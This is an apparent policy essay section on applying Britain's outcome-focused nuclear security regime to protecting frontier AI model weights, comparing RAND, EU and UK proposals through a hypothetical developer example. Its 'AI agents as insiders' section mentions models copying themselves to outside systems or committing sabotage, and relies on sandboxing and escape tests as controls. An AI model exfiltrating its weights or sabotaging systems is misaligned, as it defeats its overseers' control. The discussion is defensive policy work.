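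## How would the approach apply to AI model weights, and where does it fit badly?

Nobody appears to have proposed the SyAPs as a template for protecting model weights. The nearest proposals are an American study of security regulation, an academic chapter on principles and rules, and a European code for AI developers. They share features with ONR's system, but applying the nuclear steps to model weights means reasoning by analogy.

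### Whether to start with rules or principles

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security, though few of them worked at AI companies at the time.

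The regime for chemical plants came closest to the British nuclear model. It set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and each high-risk plant wrote a security plan showing how it would meet them. Plants could choose their own measures, but the regulator's expectations still became outdated because the government did not update its cyber security guidance for more than a decade. The law behind the scheme expired in 2023.

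American regimes that protect government secrets tend to be more prescriptive. Contractors who handle classified information must follow detailed procedures, and one security manager told the researchers that clear rules were easier to follow. This weakens the case for regulating weight security by outcome, because weights are more like secret files than chemical plants. Britain's regime for sensitive nuclear information (SNI) is a counterexample, although it too has fixed rules on vetting.

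Someone has to check compliance, whatever the style of the rules. The US Department of Defense let contractors vouch for their own cyber security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which style of regulation produces the best security, because companies publish little about their performance.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI regulation start with high-level principles and close oversight, and add specific rules as good practice emerges. ONR moved the other way, from rules to outcomes, as the industry became more capable. Schuett and colleagues think that regulators who know less than the companies should not write detailed rules.

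Their recommendation depends on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators lack expertise and information, that judging a company's practices is easier than writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that a system with more rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

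Several of the assumptions are weaker for weight security than for AI safety in general. Encryption, software updates and access controls are mature practices, and government agencies probably know more than developers do about foreign spies. Schuett and colleagues largely agree. They put security requirements "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum" between principles and rules, and think regulators could write effective requirements with help from national security experts. They want the requirements for testing models' dangerous abilities to be much more abstract, because that science is young.

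### RAND's government-enforced option

Mitch and colleagues set out four options, from self-regulation to a regime enforced by government. Under the government regime, Congress would give a new AI Safety and Security Institute power over developers, which it would sort into tiers by the amount of computation used to train their models. The top tier would be developers that used more than 10^26 operations. Developers that used fewer than 10^23 would only have to register their models, meet baseline standards and certify their own compliance.

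The baseline would be prescriptive and roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3. Developers in the top tier would also have to achieve outcomes, such as preventing "sophisticated nation-state actors" from copying or tampering with weights. They would assess their own vulnerabilities and submit a security plan. The institute would review and approve the plan and inspect developers against it.

So far this resembles ONR's system, but the American proposal has more testing and much larger penalties. Government hackers would attack the developer's systems to look for weaknesses. A developer might get 30 days to fix a critical failing and 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines for critical violations could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. The institute could also halt training. These figures are illustrative, but even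 the starting fine is far above the £332,500 that Sellafield Ltd paid.

### What the European and British codes ask for

The European Union already has a voluntary code with an outcome-focused section on security. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign it to define a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers their protections should withstand. They must consider both outside attackers and insiders, as well as their models' current and likely future capabilities.

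The code lists security measures and the objective of each. A developer may replace most of the measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, but has to justify the substitution in a report to the EU's AI Office. ONR has a similar rule for security plans that depart from its guidance.

The big difference is that the developer, not the government, describes the attacker. A company could meet its security goal easily by assuming a weak attacker. The code limits this by requiring the company to keep the risk of theft acceptable and to explain how far its security matches guidance such as RAND's. But the company makes the initial judgement, and the code does not require it to get the AI Office's approval of its security before training or releasing a model.

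| | ONR's system | RAND's government-enforced option | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which attackers to plan for? | Government | Regulator | Developer |
| Can the company choose its measures? | Yes, except for vetting | Yes, above a fixed baseline | Yes, if they meet the same objectives |
| Who approves the plan? | ONR | New federal institute | Nobody in advance |

Developers can also comply with the underlying law, the EU AI Act, without following the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers over these developers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

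The UK government asks less of developers in its *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which also leaves them to analyse the threats to their own systems. The code is voluntary and covers frontier AI, according to the government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. Its main provision on weights, as summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), is "proportionate" protection where they are confidential.

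### An invented example: a frontier developer

The developer in this example and the law it must obey are both hypothetical. The developer trains a model in its own British data centre and rents machines from a cloud company to run the finished model for customers. The weights take up two terabytes.

The government would write the threat description, as it does for nuclear sites. The National Cyber Security Centre, which ONR says helped develop the SyAPs, would be an obvious contributor. The developer would be required to plan for a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one of the developer's engineers. Some of the developer's staff would need security clearance to read the description.

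Next, the developer needs a category for the model's weights. The categories for nuclear material have thresholds in grammes, but the size of a weights file shows little about how dangerous the model is. The rules for sensitive nuclear information (SNI) are more useful because they base the category on the harm that compromising the information would cause. The regulator asks what a thief could do with the model after removing its safeguards, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it goes in the top category.

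Ten times as much plutonium might belong in a higher category, but ten copies of the weights stay in the same category as one. Each copy is still another place a thief could steal them from. The category can rise during training as the model becomes more capable, so the developer puts the strongest protection in place before it expects test results to cross the threshold.

The required outcome is that the attacker in the threat description cannot obtain a usable copy of the weights. Police might still stop thieves leaving a plutonium store, but the developer has no similar chance to intervene once a copy has reached a server abroad, so it has to prevent the transfer.

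Here the developer can borrow the nuclear comparison between an attacker's time and the defenders' time. Sending two terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. The training machines don't serve customers, so the developer caps all the traffic leaving them at ten megabits per second, and the transfer then takes more than 18 days. If staff investigate unusual traffic within a day, they have a large margin. A compressed copy would take less time to send. The cap also doesn't stop an engineer from walking out with a drive, so the developer needs separate barriers for that route.

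In its security plan, the developer claims that nobody can remove the weights without at least two people's approval. It argues that encryption, the traffic cap and control of the decryption keys together achieve this. Its evidence includes a register of every copy, key-access records and the results of mock attacks. The testers find an unregistered copy that a research team made for an experiment and forgot. The developer deletes it and commits to search for others every month.

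The cloud company is harder to fit into this approach. ONR lets the customer do much of the routine checking of contractors that hold SNI off site. That may be reasonable for a firm with a few drawings, but the cloud company holds the entire model, so it would probably need its own approved plan. ONR already expects dutyholders on neighbouring or shared sites to cooperate against common threats, and the developer and the cloud company would have to do the same.

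A regulator with powers like ONR's then checks a sample of the plan and approves it. A developer that later skips a monthly search breaks the law, even if nobody has stolen anything. A new model every few months could overwhelm the regulator with amendments to the plan, so the regulator approves the developer's method of ranking changes and reviews only the most serious ones.

### Copies leave no gap, and their value fades

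Stealing plutonium reduces a stock that nuclear operators have to account for, but copying weights leaves the original intact. A developer may therefore never learn that its weights were stolen, and a regulator can't treat the absence of known thefts as proof of security.

This is a strong objection to using the rules for nuclear material, but a weaker one to using the rules for nuclear information. A spy can photograph a drawing without removing it, yet ONR still regulates the people who hold drawings, and it judges their controls instead of waiting for evidence of a loss. Weights may be easier to guard in one respect, because a thief needs most of a very large file, whereas a single page of a secret document can be useful.

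Weights also lose their sensitivity much faster than plutonium does. Developers who publish their weights often catch up with the best closed models within a few months. Once a published model is as capable as the stolen one, a criminal gains little from the theft. The European Commission's code reflects this by exempting a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than a model anyone can download.

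Models go out of date quickly, but someone could still use a stolen one to prepare a cyberattack within weeks, and a company's unreleased models may be further ahead than the ones it sells. The short lifespan of models matters mainly for the approval process. If the regulator took six months to approve the protection of each model, many would be out of date before it finished. It would do better to approve the data centre and the company's procedures, which last longer than any one model.

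Nuclear secrecy law might apply directly to some weights. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, some nuclear information can be secret from the moment it exists. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* suggests that an open model's weights might also be "born secret" if people could retrieve such information from them. A similar argument is conceivable in Britain, which protects sensitive nuclear information wherever it is held, but the argument would cover only the rare model that contained nuclear secrets.

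### State attackers and the case for military-style rules

Foreign states are among the most likely thieves of frontier weights, and a private company may be unable to stop them even with a careful security plan. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the American political scientist Arnold (2025) says that asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". Arnold wants the government to sort models by risk. The riskiest would be kept in secure data centres that the government audits, their developers' staff would need federal clearance, and the law would treat both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets.

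He also argues that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, so a government that waits for a theft will be too late. An outcome-focused regime is vulnerable to this objection because Britain took ten years to prepare and introduce one for an already regulated industry.

Some of his evidence is less persuasive. He cites a 2025 Gladstone AI report, which found that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and that hackers could work out a small model's architecture from its power consumption. Both findings show poor security, but neither shows that a spy could copy a frontier model, because paralysing a data centre is sabotage and knowing a model's architecture doesn't give anyone its weights.

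Arnold compares AI companies to private nuclear facilities, but Britain's civil nuclear sites hold plutonium under an outcome-focused regime. That regime also has several features he wants, including vetting, secret standards and government inspection. His proposal goes further mainly by making the models themselves state secrets. That would be difficult for a company that sells access to its model, because it has to keep the weights on machines that answer customers' requests all day.

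Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could slow American developers while their Chinese competitors face no equivalent. Arnold argues that the government should address this by helping to pay for security and leaving the vast majority of AI development unregulated.

Nuclear security offers a less drastic way to share responsibility. Operators build the barriers, but the state writes the threat description and a specialist police force supplies the armed response. For weights, the law could make a developer responsible for stopping attackers up to a certain strength, and the security agencies responsible for detecting and disrupting stronger ones. The developer could then realistically achieve the required outcome, but the government would have to admit that company security alone might not keep out the best spies.

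### How quickly the threat changes

The British government revises its description of nuclear attackers only every three years. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. Better models give attackers more reason to steal the weights and may also help them do it, so the description could become outdated before its next revision.

An outcome-focused regime adapts to change better than a fixed list of measures, but only if someone keeps the threat description current. A developer can't tell whether its protection is adequate against today's attackers if the government's description of them is three years old. The developer can gather its own intelligence, which helps, but it lacks the government's secret sources.

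The European Commission's code has a faster cycle, under which developers generally update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if an incident or a new capability undermines their reasoning. A government could revise its threat description on similar triggers without changing the required outcome. But physical changes to a data centre take longer than six months, so with frequent revisions a developer could spend all its time trying to meet the latest version.

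### AI agents as insiders

Nuclear sites rely partly on vetting to keep out untrustworthy insiders. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, can have the same access as an employee but has no criminal record, finances or former colleagues for a vetting officer to check. The European Commission's code already asks developers to guard against insider threats, including models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage.

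It is difficult to keep an agent away from its own weights, as one would keep a contractor without clearance away from sensitive files, because the machine that runs the model has to hold the weights. The code's approach is to confine models to sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what software can reach. The agent's commands can then run on a separate machine that has no access to the weights.

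This part of the code suggests that an outcome-focused regime can cover a new kind of insider without changing its basic design. A requirement that no insider can remove the weights would apply equally to a person and a model. Tests of how a model behaves and whether it can escape would have to replace background checks as evidence. Those tests are much less mature than vetting, so a regulator would have good reason to rely more on the barriers than on the model's apparent trustworthiness.

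### Who would judge the plans?

No AI regulator appears to have ONR's combination of experienced security inspectors and the power to approve plans and vet staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They admired the UK's AI Security Institute for recruiting specialists from leading AI companies, but pointed out that it has no regulation to enforce.

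The small number of companies would make the approach easier to apply. The drafters of the EU code assumed that its rules for the most advanced models would cover only about 5 to 15 developers. American health regulators once had as few as 60 investigators for a privacy law that covers more than a million organisations, according to Mitch and colleagues. An AI regulator could give each developer far more attention. It could also charge fees for its work, as ONR says the nuclear security system does.

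Deciding which developers to include could undo this advantage. The EU presumes a model belongs in its most demanding category if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and the code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. RAND's threshold of 10^26 would postpone the problem, but a developer that trained a dangerous model more efficiently could stay below it. Categories based on what a model can do would be more accurate, but they would require more expert judgement, and the regulator already has too few experts.

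Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. These inspectors would learn quickly and might notice problems they would miss on occasional visits. Schuett and colleagues also warn about industry capture, and this arrangement would increase that risk because the inspectors would depend on the company for much of what they knew.
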